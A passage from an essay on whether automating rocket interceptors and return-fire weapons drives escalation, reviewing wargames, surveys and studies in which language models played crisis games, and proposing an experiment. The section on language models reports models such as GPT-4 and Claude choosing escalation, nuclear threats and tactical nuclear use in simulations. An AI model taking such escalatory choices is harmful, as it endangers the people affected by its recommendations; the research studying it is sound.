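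The low stakes of losing uncrewed systems can also encourage confrontation. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected no retaliation. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, about Lin-Greenberg's later book, adds that governments are also more willing to send drones into a dispute in the first place. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that repeated losses could eventually bring a harsher response. Something similar happened in RAND's game, where attacks on an uncrewed cargo ship and uncrewed aircraft led up to the sinking of a crewed submarine.

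In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) ran two tabletop battles between small American and Russian units. One of the battles included robotic combat vehicles, and players often used these expendable machines explicitly as bait. The units were already fighting, so the games can't show how a war starts. But an army that uses robots to draw fire in battle could do the same in a standoff, and an automatic weapon that returned fire would be easy to bait.

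Surveys on autonomous weapons have a similar gap. Michael Horowitz's *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) reported survey experiments in which Americans were much more willing to use such weapons when doing so would protect US forces. A gun that shoots down rockets protects troops, but so does a howitzer that automatically kills a rocket crew before it can fire again, so this result doesn't show whether people would accept the gun and reject the howitzer. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments on nuclear threats did compare automatic retaliation with retaliation decided by a human, but they measured whether the threat was believable and did not include interception.

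### Language models as players

Researchers have also had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play these games. Lamparth and colleagues gave the Hoover game to three OpenAI models and compared their choices with those of the human experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for the newer GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was the most likely of the three to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon fire automatically. The other two tended to use the weapon only for targeting.

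All three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the human teams did. That instruction may be cautious for a human crew, but if given to an automatic weapon that could attack ships, it would be an order for automatic counterstrikes. A militia boat that fired a rifle at a helicopter could then trigger one.

The models were poor substitutes for people in other ways. Simulated teams described as "strict pacifists" did not behave significantly differently from those described as "aggressive sociopaths." Having a model write out the team's discussion before choosing made its choices more aggressive.

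*The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) describes games in which Schneider tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Almost all of them tended to escalate, in some cases to nuclear weapons. Keating cites a February 2026 study from King's College London in which newer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were also very likely to make nuclear threats and use tactical nuclear weapons.

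The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan wargame from December 2023 in which an AI playing the US National Security Council gave more reactive and defensive advice than a human team, which was at times aggressive. This was a single simulation, so the difference between the teams could easily be due to chance.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that abstract games between language models offer limited insight into real escalation. Keating, its author, instead gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human games to explore possibilities rather than predict outcomes. He also notes that other researchers have gotten less escalatory advice by changing the instructions. Because results are so sensitive to the model and its instructions, and many of the tested models are now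 years out of date, no general claim that AI escalates is justified.

These studies are more relevant to software that recommends counterstrikes than to systems that intercept rockets, such as Phalanx, which don't assess whether a war would be worthwhile. If the software is biased toward recommending attacks, an officer who approves nearly every recommendation will carry that bias into the final decisions.

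### The missing experiment

A direct test would need to vary automation separately for the interceptors and for the guns that return fire. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the kind of game required, in which designers control the variables and run the game many times to test a specific hypothesis.

Suppose that two rival states are in a standoff and that one of them has a base near the border. Designers could randomly assign each game to one of four combinations:

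| Interceptors | Guns that return fire | What the principle predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | Wait for approval | Little escalation, but more rockets get through |
| Automatic | Wait for approval | Little escalation, and fewer rockets get through |
| Wait for approval | Automatic | More escalation, and more rockets get through |
| Automatic | Automatic | More escalation, though fewer rockets get through |

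Human teams should play both states, so that somebody experiences the return fire and decides how to answer it. A third team could play a militia that wants the two to fight and has a few cheap rockets. Some games would begin with a real attack, some with a rocket from the militia and some with a false radar track. The designers would let mistakes occur at realistic rates instead of scripting a misfire. Officers in the approval groups would get the same evidence as a real fires cell and the same time to review it.

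The designers could then count the simulated deaths and record whether either state attacked anything beyond the original launch site. If games with automatic return fire escalated no more often than games with human approval, the practical case for requiring that approval would be much weaker, though the moral objection to machines killing people would remain. If automatic interception led to more escalation, perhaps because players felt safe enough to attack, the case for automating interception would weaken too.

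Finding enough players would be difficult. By the earlier formula, detecting a change of 20 percentage points takes about 98 games at each setting, or 196 in total, because every game counts toward the comparison for both switches. Each game needs two teams of four or five people and a small militia team, so the designers would need roughly 2,000 players, more than nine times as many as Lamparth and colleagues had. Showing that automating the guns matters 20 points more than automating the interceptors would take about twice as many games. Lin-Greenberg notes that other researchers have enlarged their samples with students and online players, but those players may not decide as officers would.

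A survey could answer part of the question much more cheaply. Officers would read that a neighboring state had either shot down one of their country's rockets or shelled the crew that launched it, and that either a person or a computer had made the decision. They would then choose a response from a list like Lin-Greenberg's. With 400 officers, researchers could detect a difference of about 14 percentage points between responses to human and automatic fire. A survey can't reproduce the pressure of an attack or a chain reaction between two automated forces, but it could show whether people care that no one ordered the shelling that killed their soldiers.
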